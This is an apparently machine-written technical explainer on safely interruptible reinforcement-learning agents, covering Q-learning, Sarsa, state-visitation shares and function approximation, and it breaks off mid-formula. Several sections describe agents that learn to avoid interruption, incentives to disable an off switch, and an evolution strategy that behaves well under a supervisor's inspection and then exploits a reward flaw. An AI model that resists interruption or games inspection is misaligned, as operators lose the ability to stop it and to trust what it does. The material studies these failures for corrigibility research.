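# Interruptions and the states an off-policy learner visits: why correct targets do not fix the learned values

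## What is an interruption, and what makes learning off-policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward. People often intervene while it learns. They stop a robot that is about to fall, or steer it for a few seconds, and then let it carry on. An interruption is a period in which something other than the agent's policy, its own rule for choosing actions, determines what it does. Learning is off-policy when the agent learns about one policy from data that a different policy produced. An interrupted agent keeps learning from what happens to it, and off-policy methods offer a way to do this without treating the interruptions as part of the task.

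The usual example comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). A robot can stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go out and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. Its owner set the rewards this way because the carrying matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a human has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so the trip earns no reward. If a trip outside counts as a single choice, its average reward falls from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. A robot that learns from these averages will stay in and sort boxes. The human meant to keep the robot dry but ended up changing its task. Orseau and Armstrong warn that throwing away the records of interrupted trips is likely to introduce a bias too.

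They assume that the reward function is right for the task and ask for an agent that neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. They call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns to act optimally for the task without interruptions, even though people interrupt it during learning. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the paper, it said the agent should act as though people will never interrupt it again, however often they have done so in the past. MIRI considers this part of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to help its operators correct or replace it, or at least not to resist them.

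*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulates a drone on which a remote pilot or an onboard collision-avoidance system can temporarily override the learned navigation policy. The interruptions occur after training, and the problems it reports arise when the policy resumes control. Interruptions during training, by contrast, change the data from which the agent learns.

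### States, actions and values

At each time step, the agent is in a state $s$ (outside the warehouse, say), takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$.

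The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\right]$$

Under the best possible policy, these values are $Q^*$. An agent that knew $Q^*$ would not need to plan. It could be greedy, which means taking the action with the highest value in its current state.

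In practice the agent has to estimate the values as it goes. Q-learning dates from 1989, and Patterson, White and White (2021), in *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, begin their short history of off-policy learning with it. The method keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ and, after each step, moves it by a fraction $\alpha$ (the learning rate) towards a target, the number in square brackets:

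$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\, r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') \,\right]$$

An older relative in spirit, though a later one in date, is Sarsa:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\, r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) \,\right]$$

The rules differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the highest-valued action in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa uses $a_{t+1}$, the action the agent takes next. (Sarsa is named after the data it needs: state, action, reward, state, action.) Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, obtains Q-learning from Sarsa by replacing $a_{t+1}$ with the highest-valued action, and notes that the learner can then use transitions from any source, including older versions of its own policy and the logs of another system. An off-policy target is one computed for a policy other than the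 one that generated the data.

The warehouse example shows how much the one term matters. The trip has two steps. Going out gives a reward of 0, and carrying the box gives a reward of 1 and ends the errand. Sorting gives a reward of 0.6 and also ends the errand. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the estimates for the last step are already right, the Q-learning target for going out is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, whether or not it rains. The Sarsa target is 0.9 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, when the next action is a forced stop with value 0, so the estimate fluctuates around 0.45. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learner goes out and the Sarsa learner stays in. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa fixes this with a small change, taking the next action in the target from the policy the agent would have followed without the interruption.

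### The interruption operator

That calculation took for granted that the forced stop is an action of the robot's own. Orseau and Armstrong build this into their definition of an interruption, which has four ingredients. The base policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent would act if no one interrupted it. The interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ supplies the actions during an interruption, such as halting or backing away. A function $I(s)$, with values between 0 and 1, marks the states that call for an interruption: the robot has come to the edge of a cliff, or its operator has sent a signal by remote control. Finally, the interruption probability $\theta$ is the chance that an interruption takes effect where one is called for. The interruption operator turns the base policy into the policy that the agent really follows:

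$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta\, I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta\, I(s)\bigr)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

With probability $\theta \cdot I(s)$ the agent follows the interruption policy, and otherwise it follows its base policy. At $\theta = 0$ the agent is never interrupted. Setting $\theta = 1$ from the start would be risky, because an agent that always has to stop at the same spot may never explore beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore increase $\theta$ towards 1 during learning.

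The quantities $\theta$ and $I(s)$ describe what the agent does once someone has pressed the red button, so they are part of the agent and not its environment. Orseau and Armstrong rule out reading them as a model of how often a human presses the button.

The learned values depend on which action the log records when the human interrupts the robot. Suppose the robot reaches for a box in the rain, the human switches it off, and the log entry reads "carry, reward 0". Half of the recorded attempts to carry then have reward 1 and half have reward 0, so Q-learning will put the value of carrying at 0.5. Taking the maximum over next actions doesn't correct this, because the error is in the recorded reward. If the entry instead reads "stop, reward 0", it is true of stopping in any weather, and the value of carrying stays at 1.

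Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, treat the general case. They add to the Markov decision process a function that takes the agent's policy and the current state and returns the probabilities of the actions the agent executes. Their Q-learner updates the value of the executed action, even when the policy picked a different one. A designer could instead record the action that the policy picked, which is sometimes better. For example, one of their test environments contains a bottle of whisky that makes the agent's later moves largely random, and a designer would presumably like the agent to learn about that effect. Recording the moves that the agent picked would make the randomness part of the environment, and Q-learning would then learn to avoid the bottle. With interruptions, the designer records the executed action because the agent should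 not learn to avoid them.

### Two mismatches under one word

The behaviour policy is the rule that generated the data. For an interrupted agent, this is the base policy with interruptions and any random exploratory moves mixed in. Q-learning uses these data to estimate the values of acting optimally. This makes it off-policy, meaning that it learns the values of one policy from data generated by another. But the term combines two largely unrelated questions.

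Off-policy learning raises two questions. The first is whether the target for a state the agent has reached and an action it took there is right for the policy to be learned, which depends on what happens after the transition. The second is which states the agent reaches and how often, which matters because only those states supply updates. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* treat the first as the easy problem, about the future, and the second as the hard problem, about the present. *Online Off-policy Prediction* (2018) makes the same distinction in statistical terms. A learner can correct for the probabilities of the actions given the state, which all the methods discussed there do, or for the probabilities of the states themselves, which only some of them attempt.

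Q-learning disposes of the question about targets by taking the maximum. Nothing in its update rule touches the supply of states.

That supply is called the state-visitation distribution, the share of the training data that comes from each state, or from each state-action pair where actions matter. A corridor of four rooms shows how an interruption affects this distribution. Every run starts in room 1, and the base policy always moves right. Moving right out of room 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other move gives 0. In room 2 a supervisor may force the action "stop", which gives a reward of 0 and ends the run immediately, so $I(s)$ is 1 in room 2 and 0 elsewhere. As before, $\gamma$ is 0.9.

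If the interruption takes effect half the time, all 100 of 100 runs reach rooms 1 and 2, but only 50 go on to rooms 3 and 4. The 300 updates are split 100, 100, 50 and 50 across the four rooms. At an interruption probability of 0.9, only 10 runs reach rooms 3 and 4.

| Room | Share of updates, θ = 0 | Share of updates, θ = 0.5 | Share of updates, θ = 0.9 | Q-learning target for moving right, once the estimates are correct |
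|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 33.3% | 45.5% | 0.729 |
| 2 | 25% | 33.3% | 45.5% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 25% | 16.7% | 4.5% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 25% | 16.7% | 4.5% | 1 |

The mix of actions in room 2 also changes. At $\theta = 0.9$, nine out of ten updates there are for stopping, and moves right from room 2 make up less than a twentieth of all the data. Coverage, meaning how well the data include the states and actions that the policy to be learned would visit, is now poor at the end of the corridor where the reward is.

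The last column needs no separate entries for different values of $\theta$, because the targets don't depend on it. For example, a move from room 2 to room 3 has the target $0 + 0.9 \max_{a'} Q(3,a')$. If two learners have the same current estimates, but one is interrupted in half its runs and the other never is, they compute the same target from that transition and differ only in how often they compute it. Over a whole course of training, their estimates may differ too, since one learner has had less practice at the far end. With Sarsa, interruption would also change the target. At $\theta = 0.5$, the average target for the move from room 1 to room 2 would drop from 0.729 to about 0.36.

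### Shared parameters, stored data and borrowed estimates

In a corridor of four rooms, the agent can store a separate value estimate for every state and action, which makes it a tabular learner. Uneven experience across states mostly slows its learning, because tabular Q-learning provably converges to the values of the uninterrupted task as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

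Most tasks have far too many states to store a value for each in a table. A robot with a camera, for example, will hardly ever see the same image twice. The learner then uses function approximation, computing all its values from one set of shared parameters $w$, such as the weights of a neural network. An update at one state therefore changes the values of others. This lets the learner estimate values for states it has never visited, but it also means that updates in a room with plenty of data can change the estimate for a room with hardly any. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) says the deep difficulty of off-policy learning is that the behaviour policy may lead to a different distribution of states than the policy being learned would, while approximation makes the states look the same or similar.

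Off-policy learners usually train on random batches drawn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. Q-learning can reuse old transitions because its target does not depend on who chose the next action. Murphy's two reasons for using a buffer are that each transition can be used many times and that the transitions in a batch are less alike than consecutive ones. However, uniform sampling reproduces the buffer's mix of states. In the corridor at $\theta = 0.9$, about 91% of each batch would on average come from rooms 1 and 2.

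Both update rules also bootstrap, meaning that they use the learner's own estimate of the next state's value to compute the target. This lets the agent learn at every step instead of waiting for a run to end, but any error in that estimate passes into the target. The combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data is known as the deadly triad, and it can make the value estimates grow without bound.

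A Q-learning target therefore uses the correct formula, that of the uninterrupted task, but the resulting number is only as accurate as the estimate of the next state's value. That estimate depends on shared parameters, which are trained mostly on the states the interrupted agent reached. How far can this agent's learned values and eventual behaviour differ from those of an agent that was never interrupted?

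## Why do interruptions wash out when values are kept in a table?

If the learner keeps its values in a table and has unlimited time, the two agents end up with the same values. Orseau and Armstrong proved this for Q-learning under certain conditions, and their proof shows that the result depends little on which states the agents visit.

Their definition of safe interruptibility compares two futures that start from the same past. Take the history $h_t$ that the interrupted agent has produced up to step $t$, forced stops included, and suppose that nobody interrupts it again. From that point the optimal policy $\pi^*$ would earn some expected discounted reward, and the agent's base policy $\pi$ would earn the same or less. The base policy is asymptotically safely interruptible if the gap closes with probability 1:

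$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[\,V^{\pi^*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)\,\right] = 0, \qquad h_t \text{ produced by } \text{INT}_\theta(\pi)$$

This must hold whichever states trigger an interruption and whatever the interruption policy does there, for at least one schedule of interruption probabilities that rises to 1. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time goes to zero. Neither version constrains the reward the agent collects while people are still interrupting it, so that reward may be poor.

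An agent that already had the optimal policy would pass trivially, since its gap is always zero. A designer could therefore train the agent without interruptions and allow them only afterwards. The theorem covers the harder case, where the agent is still learning when someone interrupts it.

### The conditions

Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense if:

- the environment has finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, and the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time (a "communicating" environment);
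- the learning rates for each state-action pair add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on;
- the interrupted agent tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- the base policy becomes greedy in the limit;
- $\theta$ rises to 1, but slowly enough to leave the infinitely many tries intact.

The proof requires that all states be reachable from one another. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) shows that Q-learning needs this condition even to converge in the limit.

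The last condition pulls against the third, and Orseau and Armstrong give schedules that reconcile the two. Let the base policy be ε-greedy, meaning that it picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and the greedy one otherwise. On the $n$-th visit to a state with $m$ actions, set $\varepsilon = c/\sqrt{n}$ and $\theta = 1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. The agent takes any given action with at least the probability that it escapes the interruption, explores, and happens to draw that action:

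$$\frac{1}{m}\,\varepsilon\,(1-\theta) = \frac{c\,c'}{m\,n}$$

The sum of $1/n$ over all visits is infinite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, the agent takes the action infinitely often. If $1-\theta$ shrank like $1/n$ instead, the product would shrink like $n^{-3/2}$, which has a finite sum, and an action that only exploration would select might get a few tries and then none. Even under the permitted schedule, with two actions and both constants at 1, such an action gets only about seven tries in the first million visits.

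### Where visits enter the proof

Orseau and Armstrong need only a few lines, because most of the work is in a lemma about random averaging processes. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, state it in a form that makes the role of the visits easy to see. Write $\Delta_t(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)$ for the error in one table entry. Subtracting $Q^*(s,a)$ from both sides of the Q-learning update gives

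$$\Delta_{t+1}(s,a) = \bigl(1-\alpha_t(s,a)\bigr)\,\Delta_t(s,a) + \alpha_t(s,a)\,F_t(s,a)$$

$$F_t(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_t(s',b) - Q^*(s,a)$$

So $F_t$ is the error in the target. On average it is smaller than the worst error in the table. The true value $Q^*(s,a)$ equals the expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $\max_b Q^*(s',b)$, so the rewards cancel and only a difference between two maxima remains, multiplied by $\gamma$. Two maxima can't differ by more than the largest difference between the entries they range over. Therefore

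$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[F_t(s,a)]\,\bigr| \le \gamma \max_{s,a} |\Delta_t(s,a)|$$

This inequality holds for every state and action, however the agent got there and however often it returns. Each entry keeps moving towards a target whose expected error is at most $\gamma$ times the largest current error. If the noise is also bounded, all the errors go to zero by the lemma.

The visited states enter the proof only through the learning rates. Singh and colleagues set $\alpha_t(s,a)$ to zero for every pair except the one the agent has just tried. The lemma requires each pair's learning rates to sum to infinity, so each pair needs infinitely many visits, but it requires nothing else of the state-visitation distribution. The values then converge to $Q^*$ and the base policy becomes greedy with respect to them, so in the limit the policy is optimal from whatever state the interrupted agent is in.

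### One average for each entry

A pair with a thousandth of the data eventually becomes just as accurate. If the learning rate on the $n$-th visit is $1/n$, a table entry is the mean of all the targets it has received. Suppose that leaving room 4 of the corridor pays 0 or 2 with equal chance, instead of always 1. After 100 runs without interruptions, the entry for that move is the mean of 100 rewards, with a typical error of 0.1. At $\theta = 0.9$ it is the mean of about 10 rewards, with a typical error of about 0.32. Both means centre on 1 and approach it as the runs continue, because the supervisor in room 2 affects how many rewards are sampled in room 4 but not their values.

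In the earlier rooms the target itself moves, because it contains the estimate for the next room. The inequality above takes care of that.

Chen and Nanda (2025), in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, put the same point in algebra, for a behaviour policy that stays fixed. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the operation that replaces every entry of the table by its expected target, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix that holds each pair's share of the visits. An average step moves each entry towards its target in proportion to its share, so learning comes to rest where

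$$Q = (I-D)\,Q + D\,\mathcal{H}Q, \quad\text{that is,}\quad D\,(\mathcal{H}Q - Q) = 0$$

If every share is above zero, dividing by $D$ leaves $\mathcal{H}Q = Q$, whose only solution is $Q^*$. Interruptions change $D$, which does not appear in this equation, so they do not change the solution.

The cancellation depends on discounting. Chen and Nanda mainly study agents that maximise their undiscounted average reward per step. For the correct values, $\mathcal{H}Q - Q$ is then the same for every entry and equals the best achievable average reward. But if all entries share one schedule of learning rates, such as $1/t$ at step $t$, learning settles where $D(\mathcal{H}Q - Q)$ is the same for every entry, which is a different condition unless the agent visits all pairs equally often. Chen and Nanda prove that Q-learning then converges, in general, to the wrong values. Giving each pair a learning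 rate based on its own visit count fixes this. Without that fix, interruptions could permanently affect the values an average-reward agent learns, even when it keeps them in a table.

### Why Sarsa fails, and how to repair it

Sarsa's target uses the next action the agent takes, which adds a term to the error in the target:

$$C_t = \gamma\left[\,Q_t(s',a') - \max_b Q_t(s',b)\,\right]$$

Without interruptions, $a'$ becomes the best action as the policy becomes greedy, so $C_t$ goes to zero. Singh and colleagues use this to prove that ordinary Sarsa converges to $Q^*$. With interruptions, $a'$ is more and more often the forced action, and $C_t$ does not go to zero.

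Orseau and Armstrong show the consequences in an environment with two states and $\gamma = 0.5$. In state $s_1$, action $b$ pays 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action $a$ pays 1 and takes it to $s_2$. In $s_2$, action $a$ pays 1 again, but an interruption there forces $b$, which pays 0. Left alone, the agent does best by always taking $a$, for a total of $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. If people interrupt it in $s_2$, the same plan is worth at most

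$$1 + 0.5\,(1-\theta) + 0.25 \times 2$$

which is 1.75 at $\theta = 0.5$ and falls to 1.5 as $\theta$ approaches 1. Always taking $b$ in $s_1$ is worth $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. So once $\theta$ is at least 0.5, an agent that counts the interruptions as part of its future does better to stay in $s_1$, where nobody interrupts it. Sarsa's values converge to those of the interrupted policy, and that is where it stays. The gap to the uninterrupted optimum is 0.2 at every step and never shrinks, so Sarsa fails even the weaker, averaged definition.

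A Q-learner in the same environment values $a$ at 2 and $b$ at $0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9$. It keeps walking into $s_2$, where it is repeatedly interrupted, and gets less reward than the Sarsa learner. This behavior satisfies the definition, but it isn't always what an operator would want. Orseau and Armstrong would like an agent that is switched off every night at 2 a.m. to prepare its current tasks for the break, and they think this may require a completely different solution.

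Sarsa accounts for interruptions in the same way as its own exploration. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example in which the best action changes if the agent explores half of the time, because exploring near a penalized action is dangerous. A learner that takes this into account avoids places where a random move would be harmful, which is useful for a robot near a cliff, but for the same reason it also avoids places where people interrupt it.

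Safe Sarsa draws $a'$ in the target from the base policy, including its exploration, so $\theta$ no longer appears in the expected target. Its values converge to the same limit as those of an uninterrupted Sarsa learner, and as exploration fades, this limit is $Q^*$.

### Any change to the actions, and the incentive to respond

The modification rule that Langlois and Everitt add to the decision process, written $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, covers much more than interruptions. It can even stand for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent proceed. Their main result for Q-learning takes two lines to prove. The Bellman optimality equation, which defines the values Q-learning looks for, reads

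$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The Bellman optimality equation does not contain $P_A$, which describes how interruptions modify the agent's actions. The equation's solution is therefore $Q^*$ of the unmodified environment, whatever the modification, and tabular Q-learning converges to $Q^*$ if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often.

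Langlois and Everitt ask whether changing the modification rule would change a learning method's best policy. This can happen only if the rule affects reward both through the choice of policy and by a route that bypasses that choice. For instance, a supervisor's habit of stopping the robot in the yard affects its reward directly, and a policy chosen with that habit in mind could keep the robot indoors. An agent may respond by steering towards states where the modification matters less, for example by disabling its off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a preference for this an adversarial state incentive. The agent may also choose a policy that avoids triggering the modification, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. They conclude that Q-learning has neither incentive, because it tries to learn the values of an environment in which every chosen action is carried out, and so the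 rule cannot affect reward by the route that bypasses the choice of policy.

Langlois and Everitt found that whether a learner is off-policy or on-policy does not predict how it responds to modifications. An earlier group of experimenters had guessed that off-policy learners ignore modifications and on-policy learners adapt to them. Langlois and Everitt split Sarsa into Virtual Sarsa, which draws the next action in the target from the policy, as Safe Sarsa does, and Empirical Sarsa, which uses the executed action. They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn more reward.

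In the test environment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and in either place it can complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for completing the task is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the reward is −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

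| Algorithm | Where it goes | What it does in simulation | What it tries in reality | Reward on the path it chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −3 (forced to abort) |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −3 (forced to abort) |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 3 |

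Empirical Sarsa takes the supervisor's future interventions into account and goes where there are none. The evolution strategy also behaves well under inspection, which lets it exploit the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt say the two agents with the lowest reward are arguably the best, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

This disagreement is partly about terminology. Langlois and Everitt class Virtual Sarsa as on-policy because it samples from its current policy. But it computes targets for the base policy from data that a modified policy produced, which is usually defined as off-policy learning. The contrast between Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy doesn't depend on these labels. Both learn from the behaviour they actually produce, but only one learned to fool the inspection. The target, or more generally the quantity a method optimises, therefore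 predicts the result better than whether the method is on-policy.

In an ordinary communicating environment, an agent using ε-greedy exploration with a constant $\varepsilon$ eventually tries every action in every state. Langlois and Everitt warn that this may not hold when something modifies the agent's actions, because only executed actions count. If a safety filter always blocks an action, that action never enters the data, no matter how often the policy picks it. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by keeping $\theta$ below 1 at every finite step, but many real constraints apply every time.

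### Several learners, and the trouble with deleting interruptions

The guarantee for one learner does not carry over to several learning at the same time. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars, one behind the other, on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car brakes occasionally, but not when the car behind is too close. The car behind learns to tailgate because the passenger then doesn't brake and slow it down.

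With several learners there is often no single optimal policy to converge to, so El Mhamdi and colleagues define the property for each update of the tables. Exploration must still be infinite, and the probabilities for the next table, given the current tables, the state and the recorded action, must not depend on the interruption probability $\theta$. Q-learners that observe every agent's actions meet this definition, but those that see only their own do not. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if they match, and interruptions force the first to play 0 and the second to play 1. If the second agent currently prefers 1, it plays 0 only when it is exploring and not interrupted, with probability $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$. The first agent does not see the second's action, so its estimate of the value of playing 0 falls as interruptions become more frequent.

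Their remedy is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and to drop those steps from the data. This works because the interruption comes before the outcome of the step and does not depend on it. Deleting data on other grounds can distort what the agent learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe a case in which interruptions happen only in one state and the designer removes every transition that leads there. The learner then behaves as if that state could not be reached, and overestimates how likely the other outcomes of the same action are.

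*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, gives a numerical example of this. From the starting state, action $b$ is worth $\gamma/2$ and action $a$ is worth $\gamma/3$, so $b$ is better. Action $a$ leads to a state with two possible continuations, one of which always ends in an interruption. If the designer deletes all the interrupted episodes, only the good continuation remains in the data, the estimate for $a$ doubles to $2\gamma/3$, and the agent switches to $a$ and is interrupted more often than before. More data won't help, because the deletions depend on how the step turned out, so the table entry averages only the uninterrupted cases.

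### Finite time, policy search and shared parameters

The theorem describes a limit, but visit frequencies determine how fast the learner approaches it. Szepesvári (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, considers visits in fixed proportions and lets $R$ be the frequency of the rarest pair divided by that of the most common. For discounts above 1/2, the error shrinks like $t^{-R(1-\gamma)}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $R(1-\gamma)$ is 0.1 if all pairs are equally common and 0.01 if the rarest is one tenth as common as the most common. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more recent bound for a constant learning rate, in which the number of samples needed grows with the inverse of the rarest pair's frequency. If $\theta$ approaches 1 and only uninterrupted moves reach that pair, its frequency approaches zero and the bound grows without limit. Nanda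 and Chen let the behaviour policy change during learning, but their agent always explores at some minimum rate and is never interrupted.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly and need no table of values, can easily be made safely interruptible. The evolution strategy's behaviour suggests that some of them are not safe in their current form. Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, which adjusts action probabilities in the direction that seems to raise reward. They used a task with three options, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and a modification that favours whichever options the policy makes unlikely. Q-learning settled on the best option and so received an average reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy gave most of its probability to the worst option and received 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the two better options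 and received −0.54, less than either of the other methods. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to later work.

Orseau and Armstrong have one result that doesn't need a table. They prove that an idealised agent, which no real computer could run, is safely interruptible in the weaker sense. The agent goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments and acts on the first one that fits its history. It continues to explore for uninterrupted stretches long enough to rule out any model that keeps leading it to worse behaviour. The proof for Q-learning, by contrast, does not extend from a table to a neural network. Singh and colleagues could set the learning rate to zero for every pair except the one the agent had just tried, but with shared parameters an update in room 1 also changes the estimate for room 4. The learner may then be unable to bring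 each error to zero separately, and the visit shares in $D$ need not cancel. In 2017, El Mhamdi and colleagues warned that a network might overfit the states into which interruptions push the agent.

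## How do visited states shape values once states share parameters?

A learner that approximates its values adjusts the parameters $w$ to bring its estimates closer to their targets, usually by reducing the squared error. Each state-action pair counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. Let $d(s,a)$ be the pair's share of the data and $y(s,a)$ its average target. With the targets held fixed, the learner minimises

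$$L(w) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\bigl[\,y(s,a) - Q_w(s,a)\,\bigr]^2$$

plus a constant for the noise in the targets.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a table as the special case with one parameter per state-action pair. Each entry then appears in only one term of the sum, so any share above zero cancels, as in Chen and Nanda's equation. The best fit is therefore $Q(s,a) = y(s,a)$.

If pairs share parameters, each parameter $w_i$ appears in many terms, and the condition becomes

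$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\bigl[\,y(s,a) - Q_w(s,a)\,\bigr]\,\frac{\partial Q_w(s,a)}{\partial w_i} = 0$$

The shares no longer divide out. Errors at different pairs can balance one another, and $d$ determines how much each error counts. The one exception is when some setting of the parameters makes every error zero, because that setting minimises the loss whatever the shares are.

### Two yards and one shared value

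In a constructed example, a robot works in two yards, A and B. Carrying boxes earns a reward of 1 in yard A and 0 in yard B, and sorting earns 0.6 in both. Each errand ends after one of these actions, so the target is just the reward, with no bootstrapping. The learner has one parameter for the value of carrying, which both yards share, and another for the value of sorting.

Of 100 attempts to carry, 70 fall in A and 30 in B. The loss for carrying is $0.7\,(1-w)^2 + 0.3\,(0-w)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 0.70$. That is more than 0.6, so the robot carries. If a supervisor stops the robot in the corridor to A on half of its trips there, the log correctly records these steps as "stop", and only 35 attempts to carry remain in A. The estimate falls to $35/65 = 0.54$, which is less than 0.6, so the robot sorts.

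The interruptions don't change the targets, which are still 1 for every recorded attempt to carry in A and 0 for every one in B. Collecting more data of the same kind won't help, because the ratio of attempts in A to attempts in B stays at 35 to 30. The robot switches to sorting once the supervisor stops more than about 36% of the trips to A. If 70% of uninterrupted errands go to A and 30% to B, carrying earns 0.70 on average and sorting earns 0.6, so the robot has learned the worse policy for the uninterrupted task. It fails Orseau and Armstrong's definition even though its log is accurate and its targets are off-policy.

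The estimate of 0.70 was already wrong for both yards before the interruptions, and a robot that relies on it carries in B without benefit. The interruptions changed the compromise between the two errors. If the supervisor had stopped half of the trips to B, the estimate would have risen instead, to $70/85$, or 0.82.

A table removes the effect, because carrying then has a separate entry for each yard, 1 for A and 0 for B. Adding a feature that tells the yards apart also removes it. Let $h$ be 1 in yard B and 0 in yard A, and let the value of carrying be $w_1 + w_2 h$. Setting $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$ leaves no error in either yard, so the robot carries in A and sorts in B whatever the ratio of visits. A feature for the time of day would not help if the robot visits both yards at all hours.

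*Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) covers the general case, in which groups of states share values. Q-learning on such groups is the same as tabular Q-learning on a smaller problem, where each group behaves like a weighted mixture of its members. The usual convergence proof applies, but the problem being solved depends on the weights. In the example, the interruptions replaced a combined yard where carrying yields 0.70 with one where it yields 0.54, and the learner found the right value for each.

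### Adding bootstrapping

If a gate sits one step before yard A and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the true value of walking through the gate is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. With the shared parameter, the Q-learning target is $0.9 \times 0.70 = 0.63$ before the interruptions. After them, sorting has the higher estimate, and the target is $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. Giving the gate its own table entry wouldn't correct the target, because the error comes from the yard's estimated value.

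In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) built a small task in which this kind of error reverses the learner's choice of action. In state $s_1$, action $a_1$ gives a reward of 100 and nearly always ends the run, while $a_2$ gives −10 and leads to $s_2$. In $s_2$, $a_1$ gives −35 and $a_2$ gives 30. The best choices are $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_2$. But the linear model forces the value of $a_1$ in $s_2$ to be 1.25 times the value of $a_1$ in $s_1$.

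Santos and colleagues varied how the data on $a_1$ divide between the two states. The learner gets both choices right when about 48% to 52% of the data come from $s_1$, one right when the share is lower or between 52% and 65%, and neither right when it is above 65%. At 70%, the fitted value of $a_1$ is about 49 in $s_1$ and 61 in $s_2$. The 61 is too high, so the learner prefers the costly action in $s_2$, and the same value enters the target for moving from $s_1$ to $s_2$. That target is about 51, higher than the 49 for $a_1$, so the extra data on $a_1$ from $s_1$ lead the learner to reject it there, although it is the best action.

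### The linear solution

Q-learning and Sarsa are temporal-difference (TD) methods: they learn from the difference between an estimate and a bootstrapped target. When the approximation is linear and the policy to be learned stays fixed, there is a formula for where learning can come to rest. It uses these symbols:

- $\Phi$ is the feature matrix. Its row for a pair $(s,a)$ is the list of features $\phi(s,a)$, so $\Phi w$ lists all the estimated values.
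- $D$ is again the diagonal matrix of the shares $d(s,a)$.
- $P$ holds the probability of going from each pair to each next pair when the policy being learned chooses the next action.
- $r$ lists the expected rewards.

After a step from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$, the TD rule changes $w$ by the learning rate times

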